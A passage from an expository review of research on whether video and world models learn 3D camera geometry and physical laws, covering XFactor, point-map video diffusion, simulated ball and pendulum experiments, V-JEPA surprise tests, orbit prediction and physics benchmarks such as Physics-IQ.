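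RayZer and RUST, an earlier model with a free camera code, both failed this test. Mitchel and colleagues' model, XFactor, scored more than five times as high as either. It consists of two networks and a camera code of 256 numbers, with no explicit poses, rays or 3D scene representation. Most of its advantage comes from two decisions about training.

The first is to begin with a single input image and a single target. With nothing to interpolate between, the renderer has to work out how the view changes when the camera moves. The other is to hide different parts of the frames from the two networks. The program divides each image into quarters and makes two copies of the pair, A and B, each showing two of the quarters. The loss is

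$$d\big(B_2,\ \text{render}(B_1,\ \text{pose}(A_1, A_2))\big)$$

where the numbers stand for the first and second frame and $d$ measures the difference between two images. The camera code comes from the quarters in A, but the renderer has to draw the quarters in B. Copying pixels into the code no longer helps, whereas camera motion does, because all parts of a frame share one camera. After this stage, the team trained the model further to use several input images.

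They also tested what each decision contributed, using versions of the two-image model. The score works like the pose scores in the probing study, but with thresholds up to 20 degrees and on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows how well a small probe could read the true pose from the code:

| Version | Transfer, DL3DV | Transfer, MVImgNet | Probe, DL3DV |
|---|---|---|---|
| XFactor | 44.8 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
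| No masking | 39.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| No masking, code of only 16 numbers | 41.4 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| No masking, explicit poses and rays | 26.4 | 28.4 | 56.3 |
| XFactor, extra input image for the renderer | 25.1 | 22.3 | 47.4 |
| XFactor, extra input image for both networks | 6.3 | 1.2 | 58.1 |

The extra image reduced transfer the most, which supports the explanation that RayZer and RUST interpolate. Explicit poses and rays also reduced transfer by about a third on DL3DV compared with an unrestricted code. This is compatible with RayZer's ablation, in which rays helped, because that experiment measured picture quality within a single video. It is also compatible with E-RayZer, whose poses pass through a fixed renderer. When the renderer is itself a network, training can give the nine pose numbers any meaning that lowers the loss.

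The bottom row also bears on the probing studies of video generators, because it shows that a probe can find geometry in a code that can't be used to control the view. A probe could read the camera pose from that version's code almost as well as from XFactor's, yet the code was nearly useless for moving the camera in a new scene.

Rendering itself seems to be an important part of the training signal. Mitchel and colleagues trained the camera network with two standard methods that only teach it to give similar codes to altered copies of the same frames. The probe scores on DL3DV were 2.3 and 0.0. (On RealEstate10K, one of these nearly uninformative codes still had 99.2% of rotations within 20 degrees, presumably because cameras in property tours turn so little. High rotation scores on that dataset are therefore easy to get.)

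XFactor's success has limits. The test used VGGT to estimate camera paths, and VGGT tolerates distorted images well. COLMAP, which relies on exact matches between frames, found a camera path in only 59.1% of XFactor's transferred DL3DV videos (and in 16.1% of RayZer's). A generated video can follow roughly the right path and still contain blur and warping that no rigid scene would produce. The score also doesn't account for how far the camera moves, so the same code could represent a one-metre step in one room and a three-metre step in another.

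The researchers kept some human knowledge about cameras but moved it from the architecture into the loss, where the masks depend on the fact that one camera took the whole picture. This assumption is much weaker than a full set of projection equations and easier to apply to new data, which is roughly in line with Sutton's lesson.

### Adding point maps to a generator

RayZer and its successors reconstruct views of a scene that is mostly visible in the inputs, whereas a video generator has to invent much of what it draws. In *World-consistent Video Diffusion with Explicit 3D Modeling*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested whether explicit 3D supervision helps with that invention. For every frame, their model generates an ordinary picture and a point map, which gives the 3D coordinates of each pixel. Pixels in different frames that have the same coordinates show the same point in the scene, so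 the model learns directly which parts of its pictures have to agree.

The architecture is an ordinary diffusion transformer with no camera equations. The 3D structure is built into the data, the loss and the output. For three of the five training datasets, the point maps were pseudo-labels from DUSt3R. Of the other two, one used scanner depth with the holes filled in, and the other used exact geometry from a simulator.

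The team also trained the model without point maps. They generated videos from single images and counted the points that a matching program could find in more than one frame. This count was 95.8% of the number in real videos with point maps and 72.3% without. Adding point maps also improved FID from 18.3 to 15.8 (lower is better). A measure of general similarity between frames barely changed, from 95.0 to 95.4, so it reflects little of the difference.

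This is fairly direct evidence that 3D supervision makes a generator's views more consistent when the rest of the design stays the same. It doesn't rule out achieving the same consistency from video alone. CameraCtrl, a video generator with added camera control, reached 88.6 on the matching score and had better-looking frames (FID 12.1). The matching score also tends to rise when the camera moves less, because neighbouring frames then have more in common.

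Explicit 3D output is useful in practice whether or not it helps the model learn. Zhang and colleagues can keep the points a video has already produced as a spatial memory and project them into later frames, one way to address the goldfish problem. They can also estimate depth, with an error of 7.0% on the Bonn videos, compared with 8.1% for the best version of DUSt3R. But they rescale every scene to fit between −1 and 1 before training, so an engineer would still need a known length to convert the output to millimetres.

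A model can also produce explicit 3D without being trained to output it. Lee, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of 3D Perception in Visual World Models*, trained a network to predict the next frame of ordinary video, with no geometry in its design. They add geometry when they use the network. To get depth from a photograph, they have the system predict how each pixel would move if the camera slid sideways, and treat the pixels that move least as the farthest away. The system matched human accuracy at judging which of two points is farther. It relied on some 3D data, because a second network that predicts the pixel motion learned partly from datasets with camera poses. The approach still suggests a compromise between Sitzmann and the Brown reply, in which 3D measurements can be extracted when needed without building 3D into the main predictor.

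### The structure hidden in the choice of footage

The systems trained for view synthesis place their structure differently, but they have one thing in common:

| System | Architecture | Loss | Data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayZer | Poses and rays | Image error | Static scenes, frames in order | Images, poses in a private format |
| E-RayZer | Poses, rays and a fixed 3D renderer | Image error | Static scenes, easy examples first | Gaussians, images, real poses |
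| XFactor | None | Image error with one code for both halves | Static scenes | Images, camera codes |
| World-consistent Video Diffusion | None | Image and point-map error | Static scenes with point maps | Images and point maps |

In a static scene, every change in the picture comes from the camera, which removes the hardest part of the problem, but someone has to film or select such scenes before training begins. Zhao and colleagues measured how much this matters by training one version of E-RayZer on 100,000 sequences labelled as mostly static from SpatialVID, the collection of online video, and another on 10,000 sequences from DL3DV, with the same amount of computation. When tested on DL3DV, the SpatialVID version had 11.4% of its poses within 5 degrees, compared with 72.0% for the DL3DV version. It also did worse on datasets that neither version had trained on, with 0.2% compared with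 19.1% on CO3Dv2. The researchers suspect that some of the online clips contained moving objects and that the camera often moved too simply.

This is a problem for the claim that general methods will learn 3D from whatever footage is available. Newer systems try to solve it. *WildRayZer* (2026) extends RayZer to scenes with moving objects, and *RayDer* (2026) trains from scratch on generic video, using an extra variable to account for changes in the scene itself. *RayDer* reports learning transferable camera poses without pose labels, and reports that performance improves along a power law with more data, larger models and more computation. It argues that earlier methods were limited more by their inability to use such video than by a lack of labels. These results fit the pattern Sitzmann's argument predicts, though the separate variable for motion is still designed by hand.

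## Whether video models learn physical laws or copy familiar motion

Most of the view-synthesis systems learned from static scenes, so their results don't show whether a model can learn how things move. A generator trained on thousands of clips of falling balls might predict the next fall using something equivalent to $h = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, or it might reproduce the motion of the most similar training clip with small adjustments. If the new ball closely resembles the old ones, both methods give the same video.

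A model that has learned a physical law and one that copies familiar motion generate different videos when a ball moves faster or falls further than any ball in the training data. Researchers therefore use out-of-distribution tests, which cover cases outside the range of the training data. By this standard, a model has learned a law if the motion it generates obeys the law in such cases, even if nothing inside the model resembles an equation. Yuan and Liu can guarantee that a learner recovers a law under certain conditions, but those conditions don't cover passive video, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

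### Balls in a simulator

Kang, Yue and colleagues set the terms of this debate in 2024 with *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators on clips from a 2D physics simulator. Apart from the encoder that compresses the frames, the models started from random weights, so earlier training could not affect the results. Each clip showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways as it falls. The generator received three frames, which are enough to work out the velocities, and produced the rest of the 32-frame clip. A program then measured the balls' velocities and compared them with the simulator's.

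Within the range of the training data, larger models and more clips both improved accuracy. For the ball at constant speed, the velocity error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and 30,000 clips to 0.012 with a model of 310 million parameters and 3 million clips. The measuring program itself has an error of 0.010, so 0.012 is almost perfect. But for balls with speeds or sizes outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside that range. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

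The models seemed to be imitating training clips. Kang and colleagues trained a video generator on balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0. When they showed it slower balls, it tended to speed them up towards the training range. They then added mirrored clips, in which the balls moved from right to left. With these clips in the training data, a slow ball moving right occasionally reversed direction after the given frames, presumably because a mirrored clip had become the closest match.

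The team tested attributes in pairs to find out what makes a clip a close match. For example, they trained a generator on red balls and blue squares and then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square immediately after the given frames. In 1,400 tests of colour against shape, the model kept the colour and changed the shape every time. Tests of the other pairs showed that the models preserved colour most, followed by size, velocity and then shape. This order is poorly suited to predicting motion, because a ball's colour doesn't affect how it moves.

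The models handled some unfamiliar cases well. When the training data left out a narrow band of middle speeds, they got most of the missing speeds right, but when the band was wider, they shifted the balls' speeds towards the slow or fast end. Similarly, errors in collisions were small for missing combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples, and large for combinations beyond the edge of the training data.

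The models also learned to combine familiar elements. In a more complicated simulator, each clip showed a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten for testing. After the models trained on 6 combinations, people judged 67% of the generated videos with new combinations physically implausible. This fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. The larger training sets also contained more clips, so this experiment can't separate the effects of variety and quantity. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) separated them for image generators. With the total number of training images fixed, accuracy on new combinations of colour and shape rose with the number of combinations seen in training, but not with the number of images of each.

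Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone is not enough for video generators to discover physical laws. Their results support this for fairly small models trained on very narrow data. But clips of balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 contain no information about slower balls. The clips would be exactly the same in a world where slow balls always sped up to 2.5. As with the circular orbits and the two force laws, more footage of the same kind can't rule out that world. A learner needs some other reason to favour the simpler law, perhaps that it has already seen many other things move.

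How a generator produces its frames may also affect how well it generalises. Kang's models generate all the frames of a clip together. *ViDecide* (2026) compared this method with generating one frame after another, using puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes to target squares. The models trained on puzzles with up to three boxes and were tested on puzzles with four and five, as well as on larger boards of a second game. Models that generated all frames together solved almost none of these larger puzzles, while frame-by-frame models solved 32 to 51%. Puzzles have simpler rules than physics, but the comparison suggests that some failures to generalise come from the generator's design rather than the footage.

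### A lamp in an earthquake

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six video generators pretrained by other teams, including Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5, to predict the motion of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They rendered 5,206 videos of the lamp using 91 earthquake records and models of 15 buildings. Training used only the flow-matching loss, with no physics loss (an extra term that penalises motion for violating a known equation).

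The lamps in the rendered videos follow the equation

$$\ddot\theta = -\frac{g\sin\theta + \ddot u\cos\theta}{L} - 2\zeta\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\,\dot\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the lamp's rod, $u$ is the ceiling's sideways position and $L$ is the pendulum's effective length. Dots mark rates of change. The fraction combines gravity with the ceiling's acceleration, and the last term is the damping that slows the swing. The damping ratio $\zeta$ is only 0.005, so a swing takes about a minute to die away.

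Each generator received a first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, the ceiling's position 120 times per second, and two numbers describing the lamp's length. It generated 12 seconds of video in 2-second steps, starting each later step from the last 2 seconds of its own output. Before this training, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

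Li and colleagues tested the result in three tiers, each of which requires a more complete version of the physics:

1. The lamp should resonate. It should follow the ceiling when the ceiling moves slowly, swing widely when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency, and stay almost still when the shaking is much faster.
2. The lamp should move along an arc, because its rod is rigid. A lamp on a rod of length $D$ rises by $D - \sqrt{D^2 - x^2}$ when it is a distance $x$ to the side. With a 1-metre rod, a lamp 30 centimetres to the side should be about 4.6 centimetres higher.
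3. Large swings should take longer than small ones.

The last effect is the least familiar, since schoolbooks usually treat a pendulum's period as constant. For a swing that reaches an angle $\theta_0$ (in radians), the period is

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

where $T_n = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$ is the period of very small swings. The period is 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. For a 1-metre pendulum, it grows from about 2.01 to 2.15 seconds, so after 12 seconds the wide swing is about 0.4 of a cycle behind the narrow one.

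For the period test, the researchers released the lamp at angles of up to 60 degrees under a stationary ceiling, so the timing had to come from the generator. They ran the test once starting from 2 seconds of a correct swing and once from a single still frame.

| Generator | Average sideways error | Resonance | Arc | Period, after 2 seconds of motion | Period, from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
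| Wan | 18.7 mm | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass in three of four seeds |
| Hunyuan | 22.3 mm | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Helios | 24.3 mm | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Cosmos | 24.9 mm | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Kandinsky | 25.7 mm | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| SANA | 62.0 mm | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A seed is the random noise from which generation starts. A model passes the arc or period test if its typical result is closer to the true physics than to the simpler approximation, even if it doesn't match exactly. After 2 seconds of motion, the five successful models' median lengthening ranged from 60% to 132% of the correct amount.

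These passes are impressive because the training videos contained little evidence of the effect. The correction for large swings made up 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement, and most of it came from the 1% of 2-second windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45 degrees.

### Whether the generators copied the lamp's motion

A model could pass the period test by copying the rhythm of the 2 seconds of video it had just received. To check this, Li and colleagues replaced those seconds with an artificial swing that ended in the same frame but whose period didn't depend on its size. If the models had been copying, their periods would no longer have lengthened with larger swings, but the share of the lengthening that the models reproduced fell by only 0.02 to 0.20.

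The team also changed the earthquake halfway through a clip, by halving the shaking, switching to another earthquake record or stopping it. The lamp in Wan's videos responded accurately in 60 of 63 such cases. A model that just continued the lamp's earlier path would have failed these cases, because the path before the change was the same either way.

Another test used lamps outside the training range, which covered effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. The test lamps were as short as 0.70 metres and as long as 1.76. The researchers calculated the length that would explain each generated swing. For Wan, Hunyuan and Helios, this length was always outside the training range, below it for the short lamps and above it for the long ones. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away. In Kang's experiments, by contrast, the motion shifted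 towards the nearest training example.

Hunyuan could reproduce the law of a pendulum's motion but couldn't start the lamp swinging from rest at 60 degrees. In the single-frame test, which gave it only a still frame of the lamp in that pose, the lamp stayed frozen in mid-air all 40 times. When Hunyuan was given 2 seconds of motion ending in the same pose, the lamp swung at once and its period lengthened as it should. How a pendulum moves next depends on its velocity as well as its position. Two seconds of video show both, but a still frame shows only the position, so the generator has to treat the lamp as starting from rest in a pose from which no training video started.

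The study shows that generators can learn a law without a physics loss, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so from video alone. A simulator calculated every training clip from the exact equation. The camera was always side-on and without perspective, and every pixel covered 20.4 millimetres, which removes the scale ambiguity. The generators also received the ceiling's motion as numbers, whereas ordinary footage rarely comes with a record of the forces acting in it. (The two lengths probably mattered less. When the researchers supplied wrong ones, the lamps mostly kept the period that matched their appearance.)

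The tests also cover a narrow range of physics, and most use a single pendulum. In an extension, one version of Wan learned fairly well how a double pendulum moves and how a block rocks on a shaking floor. But when the block hit the floor, its rotation slowed by only 31% of the correct amount. A collision lasts very few frames, while a pendulum's period affects every swing. In a test closer to ordinary footage, Wan animated a photograph of a real lamp with the correct timing.

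### Surprise at impossible events

Models that predict features produce no video to measure, so researchers test them with a method from infant psychology. Babies tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. For a model, "surprise" is the distance between the features it predicts for the next frames and the features its encoder computes from the actual frames. Researchers run the model on two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and count the result as correct if surprise is greater for the impossible one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

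*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to V-JEPA, a model trained only on natural videos. On three sets of test videos, V-JEPA was right for 98% of pairs in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Even a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of video scored above chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues concluded that an understanding of intuitive physics doesn't have to be built in.

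V-JEPA did best at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape. In GRASP, a smaller version did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. These tests also require much less than the pendulum test, because a model can predict that a ball will reappear from behind a screen without representing its acceleration.

The high score on IntPhys didn't carry over to a harder test from some of the same researchers. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) was designed to use realistic scenes with moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Its videos come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path and either changes course or continues straight, with or without a brick in the way. Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by reacting to the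 motion alone.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Part of this drop may come from limited memory. The V-JEPA models process a short window of frames at a time, and once the last frame showing an object leaves that window, a model has no information from which to predict the object's return. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model failed to learn that objects persist or lost the information that this object was there.

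Scores also depend on the test procedure. *Time-JEPA* (2026) retested the original V-JEPA on GRASP, using the same number of context frames for every question. The model scored 50.7%, compared with the 66% that Garrido and colleagues obtained by choosing the best context length for each property. Further training on video raised the score to 55.6%, and adding measured physical time series to that training raised it to 57.8%.

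### What prediction error measures

Prediction error can be high for reasons unrelated to physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on rendered clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, although it should stop only when the platform is there. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, apparently because stopping was harder for it to predict whether or not it was physically possible. When a single error threshold was used to label clips as impossible, 80.7% of the clips with an opening were classified correctly, but only 27.1% of those with a platform.

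Where the error occurs also matters. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the average over the whole prediction. They tested a V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by young children. The two measures gave different results for 43 of 150 pairs. A standard test would have counted 19 of these as successes because the overall result was correct, even though the error at the violation gave the wrong result.

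Some researchers train a probe on a model's internal activity to tell possible from impossible videos, instead of measuring prediction error, and this method also works on generators. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) ran three generators backwards from real clips towards noise and recorded their internal activity. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, a probe on the smallest Wan model classified 81% of single videos correctly, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. A probe on the compressed frames that enter Wan did no better than chance, so the generator's own computation makes the difference detectable.

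A trained probe is an easier test for a model than a measure of surprise, because the probe learns from labelled examples which differences matter. The probe's design can also change the result. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), the same V-JEPA 2 features scored 41% on IntPhys 2 with a linear probe and 78% with one that compares different moments. Every score in that comparison is a multiple of 1/51, which suggests a very small test set. Hristov and colleagues got 58% from V-JEPA 2 with a linear probe on scenes not used to train the probe. These models contain some information about whether an event is possible, but none of these results shows that they apply a general law.

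### Accurate orbits without gravity

Tests of surprise use video, so a model could fail them because it processes the images poorly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by using coordinates instead. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in solar systems outside its training data.

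Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned this law should need little extra training to output the force. They gave their model this extra training on examples of the force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

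*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this failure. Vafa's model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated code for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. It never learned this accurately enough to calculate distances well. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that small errors didn't build up.

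They then varied how many earlier positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from the model's features almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$, where 1 is perfect), but it read the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's next step from the force on it, but too few to fit an ellipse easily. This problem was easier than Vafa's because every planet orbited the same sun and the force depended only on position.

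The model that used 100 positions also made more accurate predictions. Training for accuracy can therefore favour a geometric description of past motion over the law that produced it. Both predict the same path for an undisturbed planet, so a model can predict these orbits perfectly without representing force. If a passing star pulled the planet aside, the law of gravity would still apply, but the planet would no longer follow the old ellipse. Every training clip in the earthquake experiment included this kind of disturbance. A lamp's earlier path didn't determine its next movement, so a generator that only extended past paths would have made large errors during training.

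### Which hidden properties a model captures

A law also contains quantities that differ from object to object, such as mass. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Mass determines how much a push changes an object's speed, drag determines how quickly the object slows down as it glides, and stiffness mainly affects the force during contact.

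Tan and colleagues trained models to predict features from images and the finger's actions, then used a linear probe to read the three properties. The table gives $R^2$, for which 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

| What the model received | What it predicted | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Image features | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, touch and finger motion | Image features | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
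| Images | Image features and touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, touch and finger motion | Image features, touch and finger motion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

A probe could recover stiffness from the model only when the model had to predict touch. Supplying touch as an input made no difference, since stiffness barely affects what the object looks like or where it goes. This suggests that a model trained to predict only images may fail to encode a property even when its other inputs contain information about it. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) found something similar for a robot's orientation. The correlation between the probe's estimate and the actual orientation was at most 0.11 when the model only predicted future features, and 0.98 when it was also trained to predict the robot's physical state.

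Tan and colleagues then tested whether the models used these properties in their predictions. During contact, a linear readout recovered drag poorly from the model in the last row. But that model's predictions of how far an object would glide depended on drag almost exactly as in the simulator, with a slope 1.04 times the true one. For a different model, trained with extra physical targets, the readout of drag was nearly perfect, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

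*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes that models trained with current objectives fail to learn an environment's dynamics faithfully. The glide test is a partial exception, but Tan's models all received the finger's actions, so they didn't learn from observation alone. The glide test also shows that researchers need to check predictions directly, because a probe could have led to the wrong conclusion about either model.

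### What could explain the conflicting results

The simulated balls and the swinging lamps seem to support opposite conclusions, but the two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Kang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generators at the start | Untrained | Already trained on video |
| Training clips | 30,000 to 3 million per event | 5,206 |
| Video shown before the prediction | 3 frames | 1 frame or 2 seconds |
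| Tests outside the usual range | Faster, slower, larger or smaller balls | Longer or shorter lamps, rare large swings |
| Typical result | Return to familiar motion | Motion close to the law |

Pretraining is the explanation with the most direct support, because Li and colleagues also trained two models without a pretrained generator. On validation cases, these models' errors were about half as large as Wan's, and they passed the period test after 2 seconds of motion. But for lamps of unfamiliar length, they went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, while Wan did so in all 36. When a scene contained three lamps, the models merged the lamps into a single one in the middle, where every training video had shown one. This closely resembles the imitation that Kang and colleagues observed.

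Earlier video training may therefore help a model learn general regularities, such as that objects keep their shape and move independently, which make a specific law easier to extend to new cases. The comparison doesn't settle this, because Wan is also far larger than the two models without that training. Pretraining also doesn't remove the difficulty with unfamiliar cases in general. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), Wan2.2 improved at visual reasoning tasks after training on up to 500,000 examples, but the gains levelled off and a 15% gap remained between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task.

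The range of the training data probably also explains some of the difference. Li's longest lamp was only about 17% longer than any in training, and a few training clips showed very large swings. Kang's slowest test balls moved at 1.0, while the training speeds were at least 2.5. A smooth rule learned from examples will often hold slightly beyond them and fail further out, so neither result shows how Wan would do with a lamp three times as long.

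Some of the failures in Kang's tests may also have come from misjudging the ball's initial state. If a generator misestimates a slow ball's speed from three frames and then moves the ball steadily at that wrong speed, the motion follows the law of inertia, but the velocity error is the same as if it had broken the law. A ball that reverses direction mid-clip is harder to explain this way. Repeating the tests with a pretrained generator and 2 seconds of motion instead of three frames would show how much of the failure remains.

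## How physically accurate generated videos are

The experiments on balls and lamps each used models trained on a few kinds of event. People ask commercial generators for almost anything, so researchers also need a way to score physical accuracy across many kinds of video. They use three main methods, each of which misses something.

### Three ways to score physics

The easiest method is to show the video to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, and ask whether the motion is physically possible. This works for any event, but the score is only as reliable as how well the model judges physics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in a video but only 64.6% of those about the physics. *PhysTrace* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites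 research showing that such models do little better than guessing on difficult videos of possible and impossible events. The paper's own method has the model predict in words what will happen next, then compares the prediction with the video, and it identifies the impossible video in 67.2% of pairs.

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked vision-language models for numerical answers about motion and found that they relied more on memorised facts than on the video. A vision-language model used to judge generated videos might therefore accept a ball that falls too slowly, because it relies on how balls normally fall. NVIDIA found that judges were usually more accurate when the prompt included a warning that the video was generated and might be low quality.

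Another method is to film a real experiment, give the generator the beginning and compare its continuation with the rest of the recording. This needs no judge, but it penalises every difference from the recording, including outcomes that physics allows, such as a dropped sheet of paper landing in a different place.

Researchers can also measure whether the motion satisfies a known physical relation. For example, a ball dropped from rest should fall distances in the ratio 1:3:5:7 over successive equal time intervals. This test needs neither a judge nor a real recording for comparison, but it misses other errors, such as a ball that falls in the right ratios and then sinks through the floor. A low score may also mean that the tracking program lost the ball.

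### Physics-IQ and its real experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, January 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the best-known test based on recordings. The researchers filmed 66 experiments in mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism, including one in which a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. Each video lasts eight seconds. The generator receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a caption, and has to produce the remaining five seconds.

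A program marks the pixels that change in the real and generated videos. One metric compares where things move, a second compares where and when, and a third compares where and how much. A fourth compares the pixels' brightness and colour. The team filmed every experiment twice and set the scale so that a second real take would score 100%. For example, if the moving regions overlap by 60% between the two real takes and by 18% between the real and generated videos, the generated video scores 30% on that metric.

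The best of the eight models, a version of VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0%, even though its videos looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to pick the generated video from a pair, was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Motamed and colleagues concluded that visual realism was unrelated to physical understanding. The correlation between them was −0.46 and not statistically significant (p = 0.249). But with only eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.7 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Sora also often cut to a new shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which lowered its score for reasons unrelated to physics. The result does show that videos can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. In one video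 by the generator Runway Gen 3, a burning match touches water and a candle appears from nowhere, lit by the match.

### What an audit of Physics-IQ found

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) is an audit of the test, with two of the test's original creators as advisers. It found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without giving the ball's speed, so nobody could tell whether it would reach the duck. In 59 videos, the program also counted motion unrelated to the experiment, such as the apparatus turning.

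The team rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant motion and changed the formula so that every video and every metric counts equally. In the original formula, the pixel comparison had cost most generators only about one point. They then tested six generators, giving each a single frame and a prompt, and averaged four runs:

| Generator | Original test | Verified test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
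| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Its score dropped the most when the team removed the irrelevant motion, so part of its original lead came from matching motion such as a turning platform. Sora 2 gained the most. Under the original scoring, better prompts alone raised its score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less.

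Sora 2's score also fell over time, from 42.8 in October 2025, in a single run with the original prompts, to 13.5 by December and 12.7 by April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues don't explain the drop. Anyone quoting a score for a commercial generator therefore needs to give the date of the test.

The verified test still depends on reference videos, so it gives a lower score to a continuation that is physically correct but differs from the recording. It also doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved.

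### Forty experiments without a reference video

World Models' Last Exam in Physics (Gao et al., October 2026) measures generated videos directly, using 40 experiments in nine categories. For each experiment, an image generator drew the opening frame, and the team revised the frame and the prompt until the experiment was clear and measurable. Eight video generators then made four videos of each experiment, 1,280 in total. Programs tracked the objects and checked a relation that can be tested without knowing the scale or the frame rate.

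One experiment is a ball thrown at 45 degrees. A ball launched at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ rises to a height $H$ and lands at a distance $R$:

$$H = \frac{v^2\sin^2\theta}{2g}, \qquad R = \frac{2v^2\sin\theta\cos\theta}{g}, \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{\tan\theta}{4}$$

The speed and gravity cancel. Since $\tan 45° = 1$, the ratio has to be 1/4, so a ball that lands 8 metres away should peak at 2 metres. The program can measure both distances in pixels. (For the same reason, this test can't detect a ball that moves in slow motion or under the Moon's gravity.)

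The ratio earns a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + |H/R - 1/4|\,/\,0.10}$$

If the ball peaks at 3.2 metres instead of 2, the ratio is 0.4, the error is 0.15 and the score is 0.4. A second score measures whether the ball's sideways speed stays constant, its vertical speed changes steadily and its path is a parabola. If that score is 0.6, the two scores average 0.5, which gives a physics score $P$ of 50 out of 100.

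The exam also uses a vision-language model, but not to judge physics. The model gives each video a coherence score $C$ from 0 to 100 for whether the objects persist and the experiment is visible. The video's total is

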